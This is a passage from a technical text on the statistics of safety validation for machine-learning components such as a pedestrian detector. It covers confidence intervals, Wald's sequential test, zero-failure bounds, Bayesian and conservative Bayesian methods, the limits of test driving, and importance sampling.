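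Suppose a detector fails in 5 of 100,000 encounters. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.16 to 1.17 in 10,000, while Okamoto's bound gives an upper limit of about 43 in 10,000. The requirement only sets a maximum for p, so the engineer can assign the whole 5% error probability to the upper end. The upper limit is then 1.05 in 10,000, which is just too high. With four failures it would be 0.92 in 10,000, and the claim would hold. With no failures, the same calculation gives the zero-failure bound in the next section.

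*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends Clopper–Pearson over Okamoto's bound. To estimate a probability to within ±0.01 at 95% confidence, Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701 runs, about half as many as Okamoto's bound. It needs the most runs when half of them fail. An engineer who expects far fewer failures can use part of the error probability δ for a rough first estimate of the failure probability p, then calculate how many more runs are necessary.

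Their criterion for a method is soundness, which means that its intervals contain p with at least the stated confidence, whatever the value of p. Many common methods reach that confidence only on average over p. The textbook 95% interval based on the normal distribution is the observed share x/n plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. If no run fails, the estimated error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. With p = 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 runs, this happens 37% of the time, and the interval contains p only 63% of the time. More refined approximations, such as the Wilson interval, do better but can still contain p less often than stated when p is close to 0.

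### Wald's sequential test

If the only question is whether p is below a limit, the engineer can examine the evidence after each run and stop when it is strong enough. Abraham Wald devised the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), in the 1940s.

The engineer first chooses an acceptable failure probability p₀ and a higher, unacceptable one p₁. The values between them form the indifference region, where either verdict is acceptable. The engineer also chooses two error bounds, α and β. A detector with failure probability p₀ should fail the test with probability at most α, and one with failure probability p₁ should pass with probability at most β.

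After n runs with x failures, the likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the results are under p₁ than under p₀:

Λ = (p₁/p₀)^x × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − x)

The test ends in favour of p₁ when Λ reaches an upper threshold A, and in favour of p₀ when Λ falls to a lower threshold B. Otherwise it continues.

The thresholds follow from a short argument. Take all the sequences of results on which the test ends in favour of p₁. Each is at least A times as probable under p₁ as under p₀, so the same holds for their total probability. That total is α under p₀ and 1 − β under p₁, so 1 − β ≥ Aα. The same reasoning for the other verdict gives β ≤ B(1 − α). Wald turned both into equalities:

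A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

These values are approximate, because Λ usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing on it. With α = β = 5%, either actual error rate can be as high as 5.3%. Setting A = 1/α and B = β keeps both error rates within their limits but makes the test slightly longer.

Suppose the test must decide between p₀ = 0.001 and p₁ = 0.002 with both errors at 5%, so that A = 19 and B = 1/19. A failure is twice as probable under p₁ as under p₀, so it adds ln 2 ≈ 0.693 to the logarithm of Λ. A passed run subtracts ln(0.999/0.998) ≈ 0.0010015. Without failures, the logarithm falls to −ln 19 ≈ −2.944 after 2.944/0.0010015 ≈ 2,940 runs. Each failure takes about 0.693/0.0010015 ≈ 690 further passes to cancel.

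| Failures so far | Verdict "0.001" after | Verdict "0.002" if they occur within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,940 runs | – |
| 1 | 3,630 runs | – |
| 2 | 4,330 runs | – |
| 5 | 6,410 runs | 525 runs |
| 10 | 9,870 runs | 3,990 runs |

The test takes about 8,600 runs on average if p is 0.001 and 6,900 if it is 0.002. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits needs about 15,700.

If p lies inside the indifference region, the error limits do not apply. The test still returns one of its two verdicts, but which one depends largely on chance. At p = 0.0012, the test returns "0.001" about 82% of the time. At p = 0.00144, both verdicts are equally likely and the test takes longest, about 12,500 runs on average. The verdict "0.001" therefore supports only the claim that p is below 0.002, because β limits the error of that claim.

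For a safety limit, the limit itself therefore has to be p₁. Some users centre the indifference region on the limit instead, and a detector whose failure probability is somewhat above the limit can then pass quite often. In the running example p₁ is 1 in 10,000, and the engineer chooses p₀. With p₀ at half the limit, a pass takes about 58,900 encounters if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 13,900. With p₀ at a tenth of the limit, a pass takes about 32,700 encounters if there are no failures, but each failure adds about 25,600. The lower p₀ suits a team that expects no failures.

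### Looking at the count while it grows

A fixed-size interval no longer guarantees its stated error rate if engineers recalculate it after every run and stop when it looks good enough. Suppose a detector's true failure probability is 0.002, and the team stops as soon as the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limit drops below 0.002. This happens after about 1,500 runs without a failure, 2,370 with one failure or 3,150 with two. At each of these points, taken alone, the detector has a 5% chance of passing wrongly. The chance that it passes at any of the three is 9.4%, and each later stopping point raises it.

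In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that if any of the usual fixed-sample-size confidence intervals is recomputed indefinitely as runs accumulate, then for some values of p, with probability 1, at least one of the intervals will exclude p. They found that most published SMC methods for Markov decision processes wrongly use fixed-sample-size intervals in this way, which invalidates the methods' correctness proofs.

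One remedy is to plan the looks and divide δ among them, so that the union bound covers them all. If the looks are evenly spaced and each receives a fixed fraction of the previous look's share, such as half, the shares shrink so fast that the interval widths never approach zero. The widths do approach zero if the shares fall more slowly, for example in inverse proportion to the square of the look's number.

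A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the engineer may check the interval after every run. Kueffner and colleagues build one from a generalisation of Wald's ratio. For every candidate failure probability q, a program keeps a running product that starts at 1. Before each run, it predicts the probability of failure from the earlier runs alone. After the run, it multiplies the product by the predicted probability of the actual outcome, divided by its probability under q. If q is the true value, the expected product after the next run always equals the current product. By Ville's inequality, the product then ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The program discards q when its product exceeds 1/δ, and the remaining values form the interval. The prediction replaces the p₁ that the engineer must choose in advance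 in Wald's test.

One way to predict the next run is to start with two weights, a for failures and b for passes, and add 1 to the matching weight after each run. The predicted probability of failure is a/(a + b). Starting with a = 1 and b = 1, about 5,830 failure-free runs exclude q = 0.002 at 95% confidence. Starting with a = 1 and b = 1,000, which anticipates rare failures, about 2,060 are enough. Poor starting weights make the test longer but do not affect the guarantee.

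### Tools that use approximate intervals

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of eleven SMC tools, using the versions and documentation available in 2024. Of the eight tools that accepted a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method, and three of those used Okamoto's bound. Ten tools could determine the number of runs needed to reach a given precision, but only two used a sound method, which was also Okamoto's bound. Most of the others recalculated an interval after each run and stopped when it was narrow enough. PRISM 4.8.1 used an approximate interval based on Student's t-distribution by default, both for a fixed number of runs and for a given precision.

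Such intervals work well when p is around one half and there are thousands of runs. Their errors grow when failures are rare, which is the normal case for safety requirements. If n was fixed in advance, it is safer to take only the counts n and x from the tool and calculate the Clopper–Pearson limit separately. Budde and colleagues' own tool, modes, has used Clopper–Pearson by default since version 3.1.281.

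### Bayesian statistical model checking

The methods so far treat p as a fixed unknown number, whereas Bayesian SMC gives it a probability distribution. The engineer starts with a prior distribution, updates it with the results, and computes the posterior probability that p is below the limit, which is usually what people who approve a detector want to know.

If the prior is a Beta(a, b) distribution, the posterior after n runs with x failures is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). With the uniform prior Beta(1, 1), about 1,500 failure-free runs bring the posterior probability that p is below 0.002 to 95%. With the prior Beta(1, 1,000), about 500 are enough, because that prior has the same effect as 999 earlier failure-free runs. The confidence sequence used the same numbers as starting weights, but there they affected only the length of the test. Here the 95% depends on them, so it is wrong if the earlier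 evidence was wrong.

If p can only be 0.001 or 0.002, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio used in Wald's test. With even prior odds, 2,940 failure-free runs make the lower value 19 times as probable as the higher one. If only one detector in five has the lower value, as in the example from Berk and colleagues in the first section, the same runs raise the probability of the lower value to 83%. Reaching 95% takes about 4,320 failure-free runs.

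A widely used Bayesian test stops when the Bayes factor, the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, exceeds a threshold. The prior still matters when failures are rare. Under a uniform prior, the probability that p is at most 1 in 10,000 is 1 in 10,000. After 18 failure-free encounters, the Bayes factor in favour of the requirement is 19, but the posterior probability that the requirement holds is only 0.19%. Someone who interprets a Bayes factor of 19 as 95% certainty would approve the detector after 18 pedestrian encounters.

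Prior evidence about a detector often exists, such as tests of its previous version, and the Bayesian approach can use it. This is a good reason to choose that approach if the team can defend the prior in numbers. When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, so a report should show the posterior under several priors, including a sceptical one.

### Testing false-negative bounds on a neural predictor

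Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017), in *How to Learn a Model Checker*, applied Wald's test to the error rates of learned classifiers. The classifiers predict whether a system in a given state will reach an unsafe state within a time limit, for example whether a pendulum on a cart will tilt by more than 45°. A false negative is a state classified as safe that leads to an unsafe one. The researchers tested seven classifiers on three simulated systems, with two bounds each for accuracy, false negatives and false positives, 126 tests in all. Both error probabilities of Wald's test were set to 0.01, and the indifference region extended 0.001 to either side of the bound.

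The bounds for false negatives were 0.5% and 0.2%. Each was tested 21 times, and 19 tests confirmed the 0.5% bound while 13 confirmed the 0.2% bound. The shortest successful tests took 2,300 samples, the number the formula gives for a record without errors, rounded up to the next hundred. Under the 0.2% bound, one error raises this number to 2,900 and two raise it to 3,400. Only 10 of the 126 tests needed more than 10,000 samples. Twelve tests in the published table (11 according to the text) ended before 1,000 samples, and all of them rejected the bound.

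Two tests were still undecided at the cap of 50,000 samples. Both checked whether a decision tree was at least 99.5% accurate. On separate test data, the trees' accuracies were 99.52% and 99.6%, inside the indifference region or at its edge. When the accuracy is this close to the threshold, the test is slow and its verdict is not very informative.

Two details limit what these results show. Because the indifference region was centred on the bound, a confirmed "0.2%" rules out only rates of 0.3% or more at the stated error level. The false-negative rate was also a share of all sampled states, not of the unsafe ones. Only 12.5% of the pendulum's test states led to an unsafe state, so a rate of 0.2% of all states allows the network to miss 1.6% of the dangerous ones. The equivalent for a pedestrian detector would be to divide the misses by all frames, including those of empty roads.

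The third detail is that the test states were sampled uniformly from the whole state space, although a real pendulum visits some states far more often than others. A follow-up study, *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (Phan, Paoletti and colleagues, 2018), offered an alternative that weights states by how likely the system is to visit them. It also replaced the earlier Wilson intervals with Clopper–Pearson intervals.

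### Runs without an end

A finite run can show that a five-frame gap has occurred, but not that one will never occur. The running example avoids this problem because every encounter ends. Cutting runs short to save time brings the problem back, because failures after the cut go uncounted. Drawing more shortened runs does not correct this error.

For a requirement with no time limit, the simulator has to recognise when the outcome can no longer change. This is easy if each run ends in a single final state, such as "gone". Budde and colleagues explain that, in general, the simulator has to detect groups of states that the system can never leave. It then has to remember the states it has visited, so SMC loses the advantage of needing almost no memory.

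Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the underlying difficulty with a coin. Endless tossing will produce heads with probability 1 if heads has any chance at all, and with probability 0 otherwise. No finite series of tails can distinguish the two cases. A guarantee is possible if one knows either which transitions can occur or a minimum probability for every transition that can. Such a minimum is plausible for a communication protocol with known error rates. Nobody can name one for a detector on public roads, so it is better to state the requirement per encounter or per hour.

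Even with a time limit, the expected number of failures per hour is harder to bound than a probability, because one run can contain many failures. In an example from Budde and colleagues, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 dominates the expected value, and the 95% confidence interval based on a normal approximation from 500 runs contained the true value only 39% of the time.

Sound methods need an upper limit on the total for one run. In general, this limit is the number of steps times the largest contribution per step, or about 36,000 for an hour at 10 frames a second. With 1,000 simulated hours, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a precision of about ±1,500 failures per hour, which is too imprecise to be useful. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Budde and colleagues recommend when the number of runs is fixed, at best halves the width of the interval. Estimating the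 probability that an hour contains any failure is more practical, since that is again a yes-or-no property.

### Choices without probabilities

A simulator needs a probability for every choice before it can sample a run. If the model leaves a choice open, as a Markov decision process does, some tools pick uniformly among the options. Budde and colleagues use this rule to turn their benchmark models into Markov chains. For the detector that fails in 0.5 in 10,000 encounters by day and 8 in 10,000 at night, a uniform draw between day and night gives 4.25 in 10,000. That is neither the worst case nor the rate for a realistic share of night driving, and the output would not show that it came from a uniform draw.

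*Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes* (Henriques, Martins et al., 2012) uses an algorithm that reduces the decision process to a Markov chain, then runs ordinary SMC on that chain. The chain gives the worst-case failure probability only if it contains the worst choices. If the algorithm misses them, the estimated probability is too low, and sampling more runs makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

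Kueffner and colleagues instead count the observed transitions for each combination of state and action, maintain a confidence sequence for each, and combine these to calculate bounds on the best achievable probability. The method directs further sampling to where it helps most, and its results can be checked at any time. In their experiments it needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. But it has to store all combinations of state and action and divide δ among them, so it suits models with a manageable number of states and not camera images.

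With only a few open choices, it is simpler to test each option separately. For example, the team can sample day and night separately and allow each an error probability of 2.5%. If both upper limits are below 1 in 10,000, the requirement holds for every mixture of day and night with 95% confidence.

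## How many trials a rare-failure claim needs

For a limit as low as 1 in 10,000, the shortest test is one that a detector passes only by never failing. Suppose that a detector fails in each encounter with probability p and that encounters are independent. It gets through one encounter with probability 1 − p and through n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence 1 − α that p is below a limit, a team picks n so that a detector exactly at the limit survives the test with probability at most α:

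(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Both sides have negative logarithms, so dividing by ln(1 − p) turns the inequality round and gives the zero-failure bound:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

In the running example, ln 0.05 is −2.9957 and ln 0.9999 is −0.000100005, so n must be at least 29,956. A detector with a failure rate above the limit is even less likely to complete that many trials without a failure, so the 5% bound covers it too.

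When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. This gives the rule of three: showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most p takes about 3/p failure-free trials, and n failure-free trials support an upper limit of about 3/n. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so the test needs about 50% more trials. Dividing the limit by ten multiplies the number of trials by ten.

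A test can also allow a fixed number of failures. With one failure allowed, n has to be large enough that (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ is at most α, and each further failure adds a term. These are the trials necessary at 95% confidence:

| Limit on p | No failures | At most one | At most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
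| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.00 million | 4.74 million | 6.30 million |

The team has to choose the column before the test. If it switches from the first column to the second after a failure, a detector with a failure rate at the limit of 1 in 10,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

At the 20 pedestrians an hour assumed earlier, 29,956 encounters take about 1,500 hours. Ten cars driving eight hours a day would collect them in under three weeks.

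### Why an interval of fixed width is the wrong tool

Okamoto's bound from the previous section requires 184 million encounters to estimate p to within 0.0001, over 6,000 times as many. Even then, a detector would almost never pass, because the upper end of the interval is the observed share of failures plus 0.0001, so a single failure puts that end above the limit. A detector whose true failure rate is half the limit would fail about 9,200 times, and its interval would run from 0 to 1.5 in 10,000.

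A margin of 0.0001 is tiny for a probability of one half but as large as the whole limit here. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, therefore measure the error relative to p. To be within a fraction ε of p with error probability δ, their formula asks for

n ≥ (1 − p) / (p δ ε²)

With p at 1 in 10,000, a relative error of 10% and δ = 5%, the formula gives 20 million trials. It rests on an inequality that holds for any distribution. A normal approximation lowers the number to about 3.8 million, in which about 380 failures would be expected. In both cases, n grows in proportion to 1/p. A team that only has to show that p is below a limit does not need an estimate this precise, so 29,956 trials can be enough.

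### Good detectors that fail the test

Wald's test limits both the consumer's risk, which is the probability of accepting a bad system, and the producer's risk, which is the probability of rejecting a good one. The zero-failure bound fixes the consumer's risk at 5% but does not limit the producer's risk.

If a detector's failure probability is a fraction r of the limit, it passes the zero-failure test with probability about 0.05ʳ. A detector that fails half as often as the limit allows (r = 1/2) passes with probability √0.05, or 22%, so the team would reject it nearly four times in five. To have a 90% chance of passing, a detector must fail only about 1/28 as often as the limit allows, or once in 284,000 encounters.

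Allowing failures helps good detectors without raising the consumer's risk:

| True failure probability | None in 29,956 | At most one in 47,437 | At most two in 62,956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the limit) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 31% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 92% | 97% |

To give a detector whose failure rate is half the limit an 80% chance of passing, the test has to allow 12 failures in about 194,400 encounters. Wald's sequential test achieves similar error rates with fewer encounters on average. The zero-failure test still requires the fewest encounters for a team that has good reason to think its detector's failure rate is far below the limit.

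### Tuning until the test passes

A team whose detector fails is likely to adjust it and test again. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) make the adjustment part of the test. They study software that estimates a customer's age from a photo, so that a shop's self-checkout can send people who look too young to an assistant. They run the software on photos of people under 18 and set the age threshold just above the highest estimate. Every minor in the set is then below the threshold, so the software passes whatever its quality. They report its performance as the share of adults it lets through without a check.

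They warn that choosing the threshold after the test could make the reliability claim optimistic. But for a single threshold, the zero-failure bound still holds if the minors in the test are a random sample of those who will use the checkout. The tuned software wrongly clears more than a share p of minors only if none of the n minors tested was among the share p with the highest age estimates. The probability of that is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same as before.

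The tuning reduces the share of adults who are cleared. With 60 photos of minors, the three trained versions of one algorithm, OR-CNN, cleared between 51% and 59% of adults. With 1,550 photos, which included harder cases, they cleared between 5% and 21%. For a pedestrian detector, the corresponding step is to lower the score at which a report counts until no encounter in the test fails. The bound on misses would hold, but false alarms would increase.

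Less restricted tuning invalidates the bound. Suppose a team retrains its detector after every failed test, and 20 successive versions all have a failure probability exactly at the limit. Even if each version is tested on 29,956 fresh encounters, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Reusing the same recordings is worse, because a network trained on the failed encounters can learn them without getting better at others. A network that has memorised all the recordings can pass whatever its failure probability in operation. A team that expects up to 20 attempts can divide the 5% equally among them and use fresh data each time. Each test then takes about 59,900 encounters, twice as many as a single test at 5%.

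### From a clean record to a claim

Suppose that a detector has passed 29,956 encounters without a failure. The claim that p is at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence, follows from five premises:

1. Correct verdicts: whenever the detector fails in a trial, the test records a failure.
2. Independent trials: the outcome of one trial does not affect the probability of failure in another.
3. Trials drawn as in operation: the encounters in the test come from the same distribution as encounters in the ODD.
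4. An unchanged system: the detector that goes into service is the one that the team tested.
5. No selection on the result: the team fixed the number of trials, the data and the pass rule in advance, and would have reported a failed test too.

Each trial fails with the same probability p as an encounter in operation (premise 3), so the test records a pass with probability 1 − p (premise 1). Premise 2 allows multiplying these probabilities, so if p were above 1 in 10,000, a clean record would have a probability below 5%. Premise 5 ensures that a clean record was the only way to reach the claim, and by premise 4 the result also applies to the detector on the road.

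Unrecorded failures weaken the claim. If the test detects only a share v of failures, a clean record bounds pv rather than p, so the upper limit on p is 1/v times as large. With half the failures unrecorded, 29,956 clean encounters support an upper limit of 2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

Errors in the other direction can fail a good system. In a set of 215 photos used by Ivrissimtzis and colleagues, one subject had a recorded age of 6, but about 30 people had estimated his age at 43 on average. That clerical error alone would have raised the threshold from 29 to 43. A team will naturally look for such errors when a test fails. If it doesn't check the passes as carefully, it corrects only the errors that count against the detector.

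Judging a trial is harder still when the system's reaction changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a safety monitor that can make a car brake. If the car brakes and nothing happens, an assessor can't tell from the record whether braking was necessary, and has to reconstruct what the car would have done without the intervention. Their model doesn't include errors in these reconstructions.

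Engineers can make runs independent in a simulator because they can reset it between runs, which they can't do on real roads. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) start each run from a newly drawn state with new noise, and reset the simulator so that nothing carries over from the previous run.

The fourth premise requires a lot of repeated testing from any team that updates its software often. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests provide evidence for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. On a strict reading, every retraining of the detector resets the count of failure-free encounters to zero.

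### The case that testing cannot reach very low rates

In the running example, the limit of 1 in 10,000 encounters corresponds to one failure in 500 hours. Requirements for whole vehicles and aircraft are far stricter, and several authors have argued that no feasible test can show that they are met.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the argument for flight control at NASA. They considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A test that stops at the first failure, with a producer's risk of 5%, has a better than even chance of accepting a system with ten times the allowed failure rate. Waiting for three failures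 lowers the consumer's risk to about 2%, but takes 342 years with the 10,000 copies.

They then examined two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models track how the failure rate changes as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate the trend. For one program with six bugs removed, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. The other approach runs several separately written programs and combines their outputs by voting. If the programs fail independently, their small failure probabilities multiply, but confirming independence takes as much testing as confirming the reliability of the whole system directly.

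Their argument depends on how often a system has to act. The same formulas give only 1.3 years of testing for a system that acts once a day, if testers can try it ten times a second. Butler and Finelli doubted that many real-time systems act so rarely, since flight software typically handles ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993, and called such requirements "ultra-high". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate such levels by probabilistic testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels that one can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". For example, under a uniform prior for p, a system that has passed n trials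 without failure has a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half, of passing another n. A failure-free record is therefore weak evidence of reliability over much longer periods.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the argument to automated cars in their RAND report *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting p to 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile in the zero-failure bound gives 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence on fatalities and injuries before cars go on sale.

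*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this kind of estimate relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The 275 million figure is unaffected because it comes from (1 − p)ⁿ. The 5 billion figure changes little, because a fleet 20% better than human drivers would have about 43 fatalities over that distance, and an exact calculation for 43 gives 5.1 billion.

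The infeasibility argument is sound for the targets it addresses, but the running example is not one of them. Butler and Finelli classify a failure rate above one in 1,000 hours as low reliability, and the 1,500 hours of driving the example needs is an ordinary test programme. Testing does become infeasible for a target such as the one Berk and colleagues use, which is one safety-relevant perception error in ten million hours. Demonstrating that rate takes 30 million failure-free hours, or 3,400 years of continuous driving for a single car.

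### Counting evidence from before the test

The zero-failure bound uses no evidence about the detector from before the test. Bayesian methods can use such evidence, but the number of trials then depends on the prior. With a uniform prior, the running example needs 29,955 failure-free encounters to reach a posterior probability of 95%. With Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice when little is known, it needs about 19,200. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that Jeffreys' prior puts more of its weight near zero than a uniform prior does. Choosing Jeffreys' prior therefore shortens the test by about a third, even though the team knows nothing more about its detector.

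Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) does not require a full prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor only for a lowest conceivable failure probability and a probability θ that the system meets an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit. Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The paper's theorem identifies the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence that p is within the limit.

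After a failure-free test, this worst prior has only two points. It puts probability θ exactly at ε, as bad as a system that meets the goal can be, and the remaining 1 − θ just above the limit, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. The prior odds that the system is good are θ/(1 − θ), and n failure-free trials multiply them by about e^(n(p − ε)), where p is the limit. A posterior probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so

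n ≥ [ln 19 − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set the limit at the human fatality rate and made the goal 100 times stricter. With θ = 0.9, the formula gives 69 million fatality-free miles, a quarter of the 275 million. With θ = 0.1, it gives 476 million. The two methods require the same mileage when θ is just under one half. In the running example, a goal of 1 failure in 100,000 encounters with θ = 0.9 reduces the test from 29,956 encounters to about 8,300.

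Most of the confidence in these shorter tests comes from θ. At θ = 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1 before the test starts, and the test only has to double them. At θ = 0.95, the formula requires no test. The method is therefore only as good as the evidence for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest setting θ to the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that met their goals. They also suggest basing it on simple backup systems without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, since engineers can verify these by conventional means. Neither source gives much support for a neural pedestrian detector, because few comparable detectors have a long enough record and a simple backup may also miss the person the detector missed.

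CBI also requires many more miles once a failure occurs. For a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ fatalities per mile and θ = 0.9, it requires about 186 million miles with no fatalities and 3.9 billion with one. With a uniform prior, the requirement rises only from 730 million to 1.15 billion. CBI's increase is larger because, after a fatality, the worst prior places the good systems at the lowest conceivable rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵. A fatality is almost impossible at that rate, so a single one is strong evidence against the system being good. CBI also cannot support a limit stricter than the goal ε, however much failure-free testing is done, because the assessor made no statement about rates below ε.

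The same approach can partly replace the assumption that the system is unchanged. Suppose version A of a car's software has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, enough for the claim at θ = 0.9, and is then replaced by version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs 19 million, and if 80% sure, 170 million. B can need more miles than A did because it does not inherit A's strong prior. The assessor has stated only that B is probably no worse than A, and has made no direct statement about whether B meets the goal.

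Conservative assumptions can still lead to optimistic conclusions. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior depends on the question, so using the worst prior for "is p below the limit?" to calculate the expected failure rate gives results that are too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad find that even an assessor who tries to use a log conservatively can end up dangerously optimistic if the log records that a classifier failed but not whether it missed a hazard or raised a false alarm.

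### The miles that driverless fleets have driven

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, 275 million miles without a fatality seemed out of reach. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, announced an update to its Safety Impact page on 24 September 2026, reporting that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. At the pace of over 4 million miles a week given in an earlier Waymo update, the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July.

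The 275 million miles support the claim about fatalities only if they include none. One fatality raises the required distance to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category, and says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on them. Its evidence is stronger for more common outcomes. Its figures imply about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with 58 predicted by the human benchmark for the same areas. At 95% confidence, three such crashes in 271.3 million miles support a rate of at most 0.03 per million miles, about a seventh of the benchmark rate of 0.21.

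These results still depend on the premises. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would weaken the statistics, so the rate is an average over versions and not a bound for the current one. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles on a single frozen version. The comparison covers surface streets and leaves out freeways, where the fleet has driven few miles. None of the cities gets much snow.

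Kalra and Paddock's conclusion was about evidence before release, so these miles do not refute it either. Waymo's cars drove them as a commercial service, and the company uses other means, such as simulation and a structured safety argument, to decide whether a release is ready. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for dealing with the shortage of driving evidence before release. An operator starts with a small deployment, claims safety only for a limited distance ahead, and extends the claim as failure-free miles accumulate.

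Fleet mileage is weak evidence about the detector alone, because most five-frame gaps in detection injure nobody, since the pedestrian is still far away or stays on the pavement. If one gap in 1,000 led to an injury, a record that counted only injuries would need 30 million encounters without one to support the limit of 1 in 10,000, whereas a test that checked every encounter for missed frames would need 29,956.

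## Ways to need fewer trials

A failure-free test of 29,956 encounters can bound the failure probability p at 1 in 10,000, but limits on collisions and injuries are often far lower, and a team may want to estimate p as well as bound it. With n independent runs, the observed share of failures has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). As a fraction of p, this is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A standard error of 10% of p therefore requires about 100 failures, or 100/p runs, which is one million runs for p = 1 in 10,000 and 100 million for p = 1 in a million.

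Engineers have found ways to get the same precision from fewer trials, but each relies on an assumption that plain sampling does not need.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the engineer draws runs from a changed distribution, the proposal, under which failures are common. Each run then gets a weight that corrects for the change. Let P(r) be the probability of run r in operation and Q(r) its probability under the proposal. The weight is the likelihood ratio

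w(r) = P(r) / Q(r)

The estimate of p is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs. If the proposal makes a failing run 100 times more likely than it is in operation, that run counts as one hundredth of a failure.

This estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions equals p. Run r turns up with probability Q(r) and, if it fails, contributes w(r), so its expected contribution is

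Q(r) × P(r)/Q(r) = P(r)

Summing this over all failing runs gives p, their total probability in operation. This holds only if Q(r) is above zero for every failing run that can occur in operation.

The Markov chain from the section on temporal logics is an example with a known answer. Its detector fails in 0.5 of every 10,000 encounters, and once a gap has opened, it misses each further frame with probability 0.1. If the simulator raises this probability to 0.5 and changes nothing else, about 3% of encounters fail. Each further miss multiplies an encounter's weight by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each recovery multiplies it by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. An encounter that fails in its first gap contains four further misses and no recovery, so its weight is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. If the detector first recovers from a one-frame gap and then fails in the second gap, the weight is 1.8 times as large. Reaching a relative standard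 error of 10% takes about 4,650 encounters, compared with 2 million for plain sampling.

The effective sample size (ESS) shows how much evidence the weighted failures carry:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

Both sums include only the failed runs. If all the weights are equal, the ESS is the number of failures, and the standard error is about p/√ESS. If nine failures have a weight of 0.001 and the tenth has a weight of 0.1, the ESS is 1.2, because one run contributes nearly all of the estimate. In the example, about 140 of the 4,650 encounters fail, and their ESS is about 98.

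Making failures still more common can make the estimate worse. If the simulator raises the probability of a further miss to 0.8, 17% of encounters fail, but each recovery now multiplies the weight by 4.5. A few encounters with many short gaps before the failure get very large weights, and the variance of the estimate becomes infinite. Most batches of runs then give an estimate that is somewhat too low, a few give one that is much too high, and the calculated standard error is unreliable.

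To compute the weights, the engineer has to know the probability of every random choice in operation. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) calls these probabilities the "operational likelihood model". If the model is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, even if it is precise.

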